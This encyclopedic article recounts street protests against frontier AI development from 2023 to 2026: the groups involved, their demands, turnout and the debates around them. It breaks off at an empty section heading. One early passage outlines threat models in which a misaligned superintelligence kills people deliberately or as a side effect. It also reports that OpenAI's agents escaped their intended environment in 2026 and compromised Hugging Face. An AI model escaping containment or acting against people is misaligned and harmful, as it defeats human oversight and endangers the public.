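# Street protests against frontier AI development, 2023 to 2026

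## What the protesters want and who organises them

Since May 2023, activists have demonstrated outside AI companies, parliaments and government summits to demand a pause or permanent halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. The protests began with five people outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. By October 2026, a nurses' union, several climate groups and the Women's March had endorsed a national walkout in the United States. The protesters target the companies that build the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the governments that could restrain those companies.

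### Frontier AI and the fear of losing control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 but is far behind it now. Several of the companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI defines AGI slightly differently, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors and each generation speeds up the next. People in the field also speak of an "intelligence explosion", and some of those who fear one work at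 the companies. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, spoke of "a deadly race" towards it in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Some researchers think such systems could escape human control because of how they are made. Developers train a large model by rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than programming it line by line, and then test the result. Those tests are a weak guide to what a much more capable successor will do. Getting an AI system to pursue what people intend is known as alignment, and a misaligned superintelligence might be too capable for anyone to correct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes two ways this could end in human extinction. The system might act against people deliberately, for instance to stop them from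 building a rival AI, or it might destroy them as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Such systems do not yet exist, and many people reject the argument. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios also reported that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment in 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work.

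### From an open letter to the street

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The institute stated in the letter that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

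The Future of Life Institute now lists 31,810 signatories to the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that misaligned AI could kill everyone, thought the proposed six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, who researches the harms of present-day AI, called the letter sensationalist and said it drew attention away from those harms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time.

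The six-month pause that the letter called for did not happen. There was no penalty for ignoring the letter, and signing it required little commitment. In May 2023, before the six months were up, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur who had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI, taking the name from the letter. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, gives a similar account in the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, describing how, after the letter, Elmore saw an approach that nobody was trying.

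In 2026 two of PauseAI's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, set out a fuller case for protest in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They argued that politicians already hear good arguments about AI risk but do nothing because no voters are pressing them to act. Their example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI's position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They see protest mainly as a way to show politicians how many people care and how seriously they take the matter, rather than as a way to win the argument. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that political leaders take notice of movements that show a combination of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

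One sympathetic politician is weak evidence for a theory of political change, and da Rui and Fournes were also asking readers for money. But if protests work by showing that a constituency exists, turnout matters a good deal, and outsiders can check it.

### Pause, conditional pause and permanent ban

PauseAI demands that governments agree an international treaty to halt the training of more powerful AI models until they can be shown to be safe. It would leave existing models in use and wants any later systems kept under democratic control. In September 2025 PauseAI dropped the word "temporary" from its statement because some readers took it as a prediction that the safety problem would be solved soon.

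A **conditional pause** is a company's public promise to pause if every other leading company does the same. The group that marches for it, Stop the AI Race, addresses chief executives instead of governments. Sloan, a writer who joined one of its marches, admired the demand because the companies could conceivably meet it. Sloan would have stayed away from a march with the vaguer message that AI is bad.

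The group Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently. It argues that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe indefinitely, and concludes that nobody should ever build one.

The pause that PauseAI wants could become a permanent ban. Its detailed proposal accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and says that governments should then never permit the training of such systems (PauseAI, 2024). Stop AI differs in holding that no evidence could ever be good enough to allow them, a question PauseAI leaves open. The Future of Life Institute has also moved some way towards a ban since 2023. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, from September 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. It has 134,015 signatures,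 about four times as many as the 2023 letter.

The 2024 proposal also describes most concretely what a pause would involve. PauseAI wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The agency would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. The restrictions would apply to any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or that its developers expect to exceed GPT-4. Inspectors could look for secret training runs by tracking specialised chips, monitoring electricity use and visiting data centres. Narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

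Companies have since released many models that surpass GPT-4, so a threshold set at GPT-4 no longer marks the frontier. The 2025 statement avoids this problem by referring only to "the most powerful general AI systems", but it doesn't define the threshold at which a pause would begin.

### The organisers

PauseAI is the oldest group and the only one with an international structure. Its first public action was the Brussels protest of May 2023. Meindertsma now chairs the board, and Maxime Fournes, a former quantitative analyst in finance, is chief executive. PauseAI lists chapters in countries including Germany, France, Spain, Sweden, Czechia, Romania, Serbia, Canada, Australia, Nigeria and Kenya. PauseAI says its British chapter, which has organised many of the larger protests, has been a registered company since December 2023.

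PauseAI has been small for most of its existence. In September 2025 it counted just over 600 members, had chapters in 13 countries and was advertising four paid jobs. In 2026 da Rui and Fournes described an organised presence in more than 15 countries and "thousands of supporters and volunteers", a looser category than members. They wrote that it had run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. Its largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), is the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that the street movement grew out of.

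PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name and its demand for a treaty, but it is a separate organisation. It is run by Elmore, who lives in Berkeley and has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, and has been a California nonprofit corporation since January 2024. PauseAI US acknowledges that it may do most of its good without ever getting a treaty, by widening the range of policies that politicians will consider, which would make milder safety measures easier to pass.

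Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI emailed its supporters to say that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore holds that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and that there is no polite way to tell people so. The forum post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* set off a long argument. Many commenters thought PauseAI's stated reason was poor, because judging someone's character is not violence. But one wrote that Elmore's hostility had made them hesitate to join the British chapter, because they had assumed the whole movement endorsed it.

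Stop AI came out of an earlier split. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, including illegal actions, which PauseAI forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. It is based in Oakland, California, and directs most of its protests at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Both founders were gone by the end of 2025. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes, but Stop AI says it removed both men. Five people led the group jointly in April 2026, and they describe it as committed to nonviolence.

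Stop the AI Race is run by Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025. The group traces its demand to a protest at DeepMind that month, and it has marched under its own name in San Francisco since March 2026. For the first march, it asked Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Musk, the head of xAI, to commit to a conditional pause. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, which made a similar request.

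Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped to found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. The group wants citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary members of the public, to make decisions about AI development that bind the government. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports on a London march that Pull the Plug organised with PauseAI. In it, Lurken argues for uniting the safety camp, which fears a future catastrophe, with the ethics camp, which objects to harms AI is already doing. The two camps had mostly kept apart, as the quarrel over the 2023 letter would suggest.

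Irreplaceable, an American group, is the most recent organiser in the record, with a national walkout on 20 October 2026. Its slogan is "Freeze AI Now", and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that the people, not the chief executives of technology companies, should determine the future of AI. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) described the aim as a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation by Congress. This is much less exact than the treaty PauseAI demands or the promise Trazzi seeks from chief executives. It may also be easier for a broad coalition to support. Irreplaceable lists 22 partner organisations, including Stop the AI Race, National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen, most of which do not exist to campaign about AI.

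### Protests with other aims

People also protest about AI for reasons unrelated to how powerful the next model will be. Residents oppose data centres in their towns, and artists object to companies that train models on their work. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes rallies at offices of Palantir, which supplies surveillance services to police, immigration and military agencies. These campaigns are part of the history of the frontier AI protests only where the two movements joined forces.

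From 2026 onwards, protests against frontier AI sometimes overlapped with campaigns against data centres. Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026) records demonstrations across Britain on 27 and 28 February, the same weekend as the joint London march, whose organisers cited the charity's support. The overlap went further in San Francisco. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026) relays an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half of the participants in a Stop the AI Race march were from "random anti-data-center-type groups". If that is roughly right, the headcount for at least one later march includes many people whose main grievance was not superintelligence.

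## May to September 2023: the first protests

PauseAI's dated list of protests has twelve entries for May to September 2023. The first two are a picket of Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and a protest at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The third is the Microsoft protest in Brussels on 23 May, which PauseAI elsewhere calls its first public action. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, wrote on Wednesday 24 May that people from a group calling itself Pause AI had begun picketing DeepMind earlier that week. That fits a start on Monday 22 May better than Friday 19 May, but either date puts the picket before the Brussels protest, as in PauseAI's list.

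PauseAI called ten of the twelve protests. It marks the other two, at University College London on 24 May and at Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September, as not officially its own.

The London organisers planned two protests outside DeepMind's building near King's Cross, at lunchtime on the Friday and in the early evening on the Monday. Over the weekend, they planned to recruit outside a London conference of effective altruists. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many already worried about AI. The organisers wanted a worldwide moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4. They promised to stay on the public pavement and talk politely with DeepMind's staff. They hoped that up to 30 people would come and that the protest might become weekly. No turnout figure has been found for the London picket or the San Francisco protest.

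### Microsoft in Brussels, 23 May

The Brussels protest took place in the middle of a Tuesday outside the Microsoft Innovation Center on Rue Montoyer. Politico counted five people.

Microsoft was a less obvious target than OpenAI, which had built GPT-4. PauseAI (2023) chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which in PauseAI's view put it in a good position to take responsibility and support a pause. PauseAI also described Microsoft as locked in a race with companies such as Google and Anthropic. Such a race gives each company a reason to make its models more capable and to spend as little effort as possible on safety.

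PauseAI's main demand, which Microsoft could not grant, was for governments, and the European Union in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until society was prepared. PauseAI argued in its press release that companies would not stop voluntarily, because they would lose ground to competitors, so governments had to make them stop. It added that each government also had reasons not to be the first to pause. PauseAI concluded that only an agreement between countries would solve both problems, and that countries could start to make one at a summit.

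The press release opened by saying that half of AI researchers put the chance that superhuman AI would end humanity at 10 per cent or more. It asked whether readers would board a plane if half of the engineers thought it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The next day, a protester in London cited what appears to be the same survey more carefully, saying that 48 per cent of the experts surveyed gave a 10 per cent or greater chance of human extinction or other grave threats. The press release had used the evidence loosely, generalising from the survey's respondents to all AI researchers and treating a figure that included other grave threats as one for extinction alone. The figure is still alarming with both corrections.

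About two weeks later, on 7 June, the British government announced that it would host the first AI Safety Summit that autumn. PauseAI had asked for something similar, but there is no evidence that the five-person protest in Brussels influenced the decision. The heads of AI companies were already discussing regulation with governments. Altman, for example, was due to have dinner with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, the day after the protest.

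### Sam Altman in London, 23 and 24 May

Altman was on a world tour that month, and people protested at London talks on two consecutive days. VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman's talk in London* (2023) reports that a group of students held the first protest on 23 May at the Londoner hotel, where Altman spoke to the Oxford Guild Business Society. Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023), drawing on a Guardian account, reports that Altman talked with the protesters afterwards and debated AGI safety with one of them. He did not change the student's mind, but thought such conversations were good to have. PauseAI's list does not include this protest.

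The next day Altman spoke at University College London. Kahn describes a queue for the 985-seat auditorium that ran up several flights of stairs and most of the way down a city block, past "a half-dozen young men" with signs. The hall was packed, so the audience outnumbered the protesters by more than a hundred to one. One protester used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex and risking humanity's destruction for his ego. Between chants, the protesters talked with curious people in the queue.

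Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old graduate student at the university, helped organise the protest. Stewart told Kahn that the group was not affiliated with PauseAI, though the two shared many goals, and that it wanted to pressure politicians by raising public awareness. Stewart listed worries about jobs, bias, misinformation and polarisation before turning to threats to human existence. The group had not quite settled on one demand. On its signs, it told OpenAI to abandon AGI, while Stewart asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment.

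Kahn reports no exchange between Altman and the protesters at the university, but inside, Altman agreed with much of what they said. He wanted the world to treat the largest systems, which might lead to superintelligence, at least as seriously as nuclear material, and had just co-written a post calling for an international agency to police them. Altman and the protesters disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Altman had once imagined superintelligence as a single, extremely capable and inherently very dangerous system. He now thought people might instead use billions of copies of ever better tools, and that some versions of superintelligence could be controlled. Stewart's group wanted researchers to show how to control superintelligence before anyone built it.

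### June to August

PauseAI protested at the United Nations building in New York on 3 June and in Parliament Square in London on 8 June, the day after the British government announced its summit. A protest in Melbourne followed on 16 June. Three more took place in London, on 29 June, 13 July and 18 July, and one in the Netherlands on 11 August.

The protest of 29 June is the best documented of these. Volunteers gathered outside the Office for AI, part of the British government's science and technology department, to ask Sunak to pause the development of more dangerous AI systems in Britain. PauseAI (2023) pointed to an inconsistency. Sunak had just set up an AI safety taskforce with an initial £100 million, but had also said that it would "dramatically speed up UK AI capability". Its new head, Ian Hogarth, had published an article in April calling for the race towards "God-like AI" to slow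 down.

In Brussels, PauseAI had argued that a national pause was difficult because no country wanted to go first. Five weeks later, in London, it asked Britain to go first, arguing that this would set a precedent and make a global pause more likely. One protester thought that a pause by Britain and the United States alone, lasting until the summit, would be a huge step. PauseAI's two positions are compatible if a country can be persuaded to accept the disadvantages of going first. In its press release, the only reasons PauseAI gave for Britain to do so were the prestige of hosting the summit and the country's concentration of AI safety experts.

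Only three protests in this period have a turnout figure, and each figure comes from a single source.

| Date (2023) | Place | Called by | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19–22 May | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | no figure found |
| 20 May | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI | no figure found |
| 23 May | Microsoft, Brussels | PauseAI | 5 (Politico) |
| 23 May | Altman's talk at the Londoner hotel, London | students | no figure found |
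| 24 May | Altman's talk at University College London | Stewart's group | about 6 (Kahn) |
| 3 June | UN building, New York | PauseAI | no figure found |
| 8 June | Parliament Square, London | PauseAI | no figure found |
| 16 June | Melbourne | PauseAI | no figure found |
| 29 June | Office for AI, London | PauseAI | no figure found |
| 13 July | London | PauseAI | no figure found |
| 18 July | London | PauseAI | no figure found |
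| 11 August | Netherlands | PauseAI | no figure found |
| 29 September | Meta, San Francisco | Holly Elmore | 25 (Elmore) |

### Meta and the release of model weights

On Friday 29 September, Elmore, who later founded PauseAI US, led a protest outside Meta's office on Howard Street in San Francisco over the way Meta distributed its models. Meta could have met the demand and kept training larger models, so the protest was not a call for a pause.

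A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone with the weights, suitable hardware and some expertise can run and modify the model. In February 2023 Meta gave AI researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within weeks someone leaked them online, according to an IEEE Spectrum passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research. In July Meta released Llama 2 to the public for research and commercial use. OpenAI had once published its models too but later decided this was unwise, according to *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023).

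In the call for the protest, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) asked Meta to stop releasing weights and to take responsibility for harms caused by its AIs. The word "irreversible" referred to the difference between releasing a model's weights and offering access through an interface, which the protesters' press release explained in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). OpenAI and Google kept their weights private and offered their models through an interface. Their users got a version trained to behave safely, and the company could filter inputs and outputs. Someone who runs the model from its weights faces no such filters and can also strip out the safety training. If the model later turns out to be dangerous, the developer cannot recall the copies.

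Meta had also released a base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to remove. Elmore did not know this when she wrote the call. She learned it when a commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI risk, objected that her talk of removing safety measures was misleading. The press release mentions the base version.

The press release listed large-scale phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and help with planning biological attacks as possible misuses of such models. Peter S. Park, an MIT researcher working on existential risk from AI, said in a statement that people were already using openly released models to make non-consensual pornography and hateful content. Elmore wanted governments to regulate AI like medicines and airliners, requiring proof of safety before release.

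### The case for open release

The protesters were right that nobody can recall model weights once they are public. People disagreed about how harmful releasing them would be and whether the harm would outweigh the benefits.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was the best-known defender of open release. According to the protesters, he was not worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI, even AI with superhuman abilities, and Meta trusted that "good guy AIs" would beat "bad guy AIs". Upcarta's *Why Meta is giving away its extremely powerful AI model* (2023) records that in July LeCun had shared a more modest argument by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan argued that the hard part for bad actors had always been distributing misinformation and persuading people, not producing it, and that neither open nor closed AI models had made those steps easier.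 This is a good reply to fears about propaganda, but it does not apply to cyberattacks or biological weapons, because an attacker who gets expert help does not need to persuade the public.

Others defended openness because outsiders who cannot inspect a model have to take the company's word for what it does, and because closed models leave a few companies in control of the technology. DailyAI, reporting on the protest, suggested that leaving AI to a select few might be no better than releasing it. Altman took a middle position in London in May, saying that it would be a shame to stop open-source AI but warning that users of open models could remove the guardrails against misinformation.

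Meta also had commercial reasons. Bloomberg (2023) reported in November that executives had so far seen no major drawbacks and planned to keep the models free and profit from products built on them. LeCun said there was "really no commercial downside". This explains why Meta could afford to give its models away, but doesn't show whether doing so was safe.

Some arguments for release came from people who shared Elmore's fears. In the LessWrong discussion under *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, one commenter wrote that Meta's models trailed the frontier, so releasing them added little danger, while safety researchers gained models they could study freely. Another suggested that free models would reduce the income of OpenAI and Google, the companies closest to building something dangerous. The same commenter acknowledged that researchers trying to make models more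 capable could also experiment on the free models, and that volunteers might find ways to train and run models faster.

Llama 2 was a weak example for the protesters, because it was less capable than the best closed models and most of the worst harms they listed had not yet happened. Their case against Meta's policy was stronger, because Meta had said it would keep releasing the weights of new models, and the argument that its models were too weak to matter would no longer hold as they improved. Elmore told reporters outside the office that the policy would become more dangerous as the models became more powerful.

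### How the press and AI researchers reacted

Politico and Euronews both covered the handful of people who protested in Brussels. *Go Mobilize?*, a study comparing AI protests with earlier ones against genetically modified crops, found that AI protests had received more media coverage than their small numbers would suggest. It also found few policymakers who regarded AI as an existential risk, and left unclear whether any supported a pause.

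In The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore said journalists were so interested in the Meta protest that she almost couldn't handle it. She suspected that many already wanted to say things about Meta and that the protest gave them an occasion. A crowd outside a company's door was also a simpler story than a demand for government action. She wondered whether novelty had helped, since this might have been the first AI safety protest in the United States, but PauseAI lists two earlier ones, in San Francisco and New York. The interviewer, Michaël Trazzi, who now runs Stop the AI Race, guessed that about ten people had come. Elmore said there were 25, and Trazzi admitted he hadn't counted. DailyAI gave no number and mentioned only "a group of protestors". One of their banners read "Don't open source doomsday".

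People who worked on AI safety were divided, and many were embarrassed. One LessWrong commenter called the planned protest "kind of cringe". The commenter did not endorse this reaction, but suggested that it arose because protesting is what the weak side does, so a protest might tell people like LeCun that they could safely ignore the protesters. Another argued that protests work when nearly everyone agrees with you but few are paying attention, and that people still disagreed about the danger of AI. This commenter also thought Meta was a poor target, because giving something away looks generous and a protest against it could make OpenAI, which had more advanced models, look responsible by comparison. Elmore answered that the controversy was mostly confined to LessWrong and the technology industry, and that polls showed the public favoured slowing AI down.

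Some sympathisers also disputed Elmore's claim that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". They said that current models were far less dangerous than the systems they feared, and that people would find it hard to believe a movement later if it raised the alarm too early. Elmore also removed a line accusing Meta of wrongly calling its models open source. Readers had found it confusing, and it fitted poorly with a protest against too much openness.

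Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, carried a sign at the Meta protest that said "Careful Now" because he could not think of anything else he fully believed that was short enough to fit. He explained his discomfort to Elmore in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, published by jacobjacob. Miles had come to think that a pause would be better than no pause, but he was not convinced that campaigning for one would make the world better, because political action so often has the opposite of its intended effect. Elmore replied that a slogan only has to point in the right direction. Even that had been hard for her at Meta. She had thought "don't share your model weights" was a simple message, but people misread it in ways she had not foreseen, and someone on Twitter implied she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies could not build models as powerful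 as Meta's.

She concluded that the dispute over weights needed too much explaining, even to knowledgeable people. "Pause AI" was easier to understand, and people could support it for different reasons, so she planned to build the next several protests around that demand.

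## October and November 2023: the first coordinated protest day and the Bletchley Park summit

On Saturday 21 October 2023, PauseAI and allied groups held the first coordinated protest day against frontier AI, calling demonstrations in several countries. Eleven days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and PauseAI protested outside.

### One date in several countries

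PauseAI had argued since May that a pause would need an international agreement. A protest in one city usually addresses only one government, so it is a poor way to get such an agreement. The summit gave the organisers a reason to act in several countries at once, since protesters in each could appeal to the delegates their government was about to send. The organisers did not explain why they chose 21 October. It was a Saturday, when people with jobs could come, and it left delegates more than a week to hear about the protests before they met.

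The organisers already knew that the hosts did not want a pause. PauseAI's press release for the day quoted Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, as saying that "Pausing AI development now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the summit (PauseAI, 2023).

PauseAI wanted policymakers to ban companies from building superintelligence. It wanted the rules to apply before training began, because a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. It asked the summit's invitees to put safety above economic growth. It asked the companies only to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. This was a milder demand than the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race marched for in 2026, which would commit a company to act.

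### 21 October, place by place

The evening before, Elmore (2023) announced in *TOMORROW* the largest AI safety protest to date, in seven places across six countries. The plan had changed several times. In September the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, had advertised events in Brussels and Italy, and PauseAI had promised protests in eight countries, including Israel and Germany, in its press release.

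| Place | Campaign for AI Safety, September | PauseAI, press release | Elmore, 20 October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | yes | yes | yes |
| Boston | no | no | yes |
| London | yes | yes | yes |
| The Hague | yes | yes | yes |
| Melbourne | no | yes | yes |
| Ottawa | no | yes | yes |
| Copenhagen | no | yes | yes |
| Germany | yes | yes (Berlin) | no |
| Jerusalem | yes | yes | no |
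| Brussels | yes | no | no |
| Italy | yes | no | no |

Afterwards the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that protests had taken place around the world. It mentioned "stirring speeches" but named no speakers and gave no numbers. PauseAI's list of past protests has a single line for the whole day. For most of the places, the main evidence that anyone gathered is an advance announcement, and the organisers had already changed the list of places more than once.

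The London protest was due to start at 2pm in Parliament Square Gardens. Alistair Stewart, who had helped organise the protest at University College London in May, spoke for PauseAI. Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, described him as one of its founders in Britain. Stewart talked to Foot about job losses, disinformation and government surveillance before human extinction. He was slightly more optimistic about politicians than before, because the British government seemed to be taking AI seriously compared with others. "Our job as protesters is to be saying we are not doing enough," he said. A separate group, Align the World, organised the Ottawa protest.

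San Francisco is the only place with an attendance estimate. Elmore had posted the same call on LessWrong, where an attendee commenting under *Tomorrow* put the number at 30 to 40. That is more than the 25 Elmore counted outside Meta three weeks earlier, the highest known figure for any previous protest. The day as a whole was therefore very probably the largest yet, as advertised. But in the comments on the dialogue that jacobjacob published, a volunteer for the San Francisco protest had predicted "hundreds of people". To reach even 200, the other six places would have needed nearly 30 people each. That seems doubtful, because San Francisco had an unusually large community of people already worried about AI.

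Most of the San Francisco protesters came from that community. The same participant knew about 80 per cent personally, from local circles of rationalists (the community around LessWrong), effective altruists and alignment researchers. Passers-by seemed fairly sympathetic. Perhaps a quarter of the groups took a flier, and a few drivers honked in support. The participant guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest in two hours, but did not know what good that did. The participant thought PauseAI had not yet started an independent protest movement, and that most of the benefit would come only if the protests grew much larger.

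The organiser thought the protest had been cheap, at about $2,000 excluding her own salary. The participant disagreed, valuing many of the protesters' time at $100 an hour or more and estimating the real cost at over $10,000. Thirty-five people for two hours at $100 an hour comes to $7,000, so the estimate is about right with travel included, if the protesters would otherwise have been working. Another commenter doubted that they would have been working on a Saturday. A third had found the day so valuable that they would have paid to attend.

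### Whether to protest at all

This was a small part of a wider argument among people who already feared advanced AI. In September the Effective Altruism Forum had run the *AI Pause Debate*, a series of posts on whether to push for a pause, in which Elmore argued for taking the issue to the public.

Miles had pointed out that a pause could be a good idea even if campaigning for one was not. Campaigning could also be a good idea even if a pause was not. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a forum post promoting the October protests, said that calling for a wise pause might make companies hostile to anyone who talked about extinction, while calling for an unwise one might still do good by making them try harder on safety. In the dialogue published by jacobjacob, Elmore told Miles that a co-organiser of the 21 October protest was not sure a pause would be good but was more confident that advocating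 one was good.

The main technical objection to a pause was hardware overhang. If chips kept improving while training stopped, capabilities might jump when the pause ended instead of rising gradually. Supporters hoped that alignment researchers would use the extra time to catch up, but that depends on whether they can make progress by studying existing models or need more advanced ones. A commenter on the dialogue raised a political objection, expecting Russia and China to use a Western pause to get ahead and doubting that the United States would impose serious sanctions to stop them. PauseAI's proposed treaty was meant to prevent this, but it would need those same countries to agree.

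One LessWrong commenter objected to protest itself, calling it a "symmetric weapon" that works as well for a bad cause as for a good one. The commenter argued that protests also commit a movement to positions it may later want to drop, encourage an us-against-them mentality, and reduce an argument to what fits on a poster. In the commenter's view, anyone with a background in AI safety would do more good by reading, writing papers or running experiments. The commenter also saw no need to raise awareness, because "pretty much everyone" already knew about the problem.

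Another commenter thought the last claim was false outside technology circles. In this commenter's experience, even well-educated people knew of extinction risk from AI only through fiction. The commenter added that people who heard the academic arguments would notice that nobody was angry or protesting, and might conclude that the experts did not really believe them. Elmore had turned to protest partly for this reason. A protest can show how strongly people hold a belief, which is a good answer to the charge that protests carry no information. But people can hold false beliefs just as strongly, so this doesn't answer the charge of symmetry.

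Miles doubted that activists mattered as much as inventors. He thought effective birth control might have done more for women than campaigning for their rights, and expected cheap clean energy to matter more than climate protests. Elmore largely agreed about history but thought it did not settle the present question of whether advocacy could delay AGI long enough for people to make it safe. She also suspected that many sympathisers stayed away because they worried about their job prospects and thought the AI labs would dislike the protests. Miles called that "straightforward cowardice". By the end he thought that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy seriously might be a failure of rationality. He wanted somebody to take up advocacy, though he still did not want to do it himself.

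The Meta protest had already raised the worry that alarmism would damage the field's credibility. One commenter under *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)* replied that climate protesters had not discredited climate scientists. The comparison is imperfect, because climate science was an established discipline with decades of measurements behind it, while AI safety researchers were warning about systems that did not yet exist.

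Two days after the protests, Stephen Clare argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that pausing AI might be good policy but was bad politics. He pointed out that people who oppose new housing in England rarely say they are against houses, and instead ask for conditions that few developers can meet. Clare thought campaigners should demand audits and proof of safety, which would be harder to argue against than a halt. One reply included survey estimates that 51 per cent of the public would support a pause on AI research, while 70 per cent wanted AI regulated. Others replied that opponents of genetically modified crops and nuclear power had been open about what they opposed, and that extreme demands from climate protesters had helped make moderate targets acceptable.

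A LessWrong commenter had the opposite worry, that regular protesters would find a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 a "ridiculously lightweight ask" and wonder why nobody was demanding that OpenAI delete GPT-4 as well. If both Clare and this commenter were right, PauseAI's demand was too radical for many AI safety researchers and too timid for experienced activists. This would help explain why so few people came from outside the San Francisco organisers' own circles.

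### The Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak's government held the summit on 1 and 2 November at the country estate where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended, along with AI companies, academics and a few civil society groups. The United States and China both took part (Chan and Lawless, 2023). Participants included the American vice president, Kamala Harris, as well as Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the 2023 open letter.

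All the governments present signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that frontier AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that their developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe. They also resolved to cooperate on a broad range of AI risks. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* described a moratorium on more powerful models as "conspicuously missing" from the discussions.

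On the summit's second day, governments and companies set out a plan for testing the safety of frontier models, and the British government announced a "State of the Science" report, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). Companies also promised Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to their models for evaluation. These promises were voluntary, as were the safety policies many of the companies had published before the summit. Fifteen academics reviewed the policies and found that the leading companies were not meeting the British government's best practices.

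Ciaran Martin said in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping". Many people were more impressed by President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, which covered safety tests as well as civil rights and privacy. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz objected to the prominence of technology executives, who in her view could not regulate themselves. The protesters also complained that politicians were mostly listening to company chiefs.

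### Outside the fence

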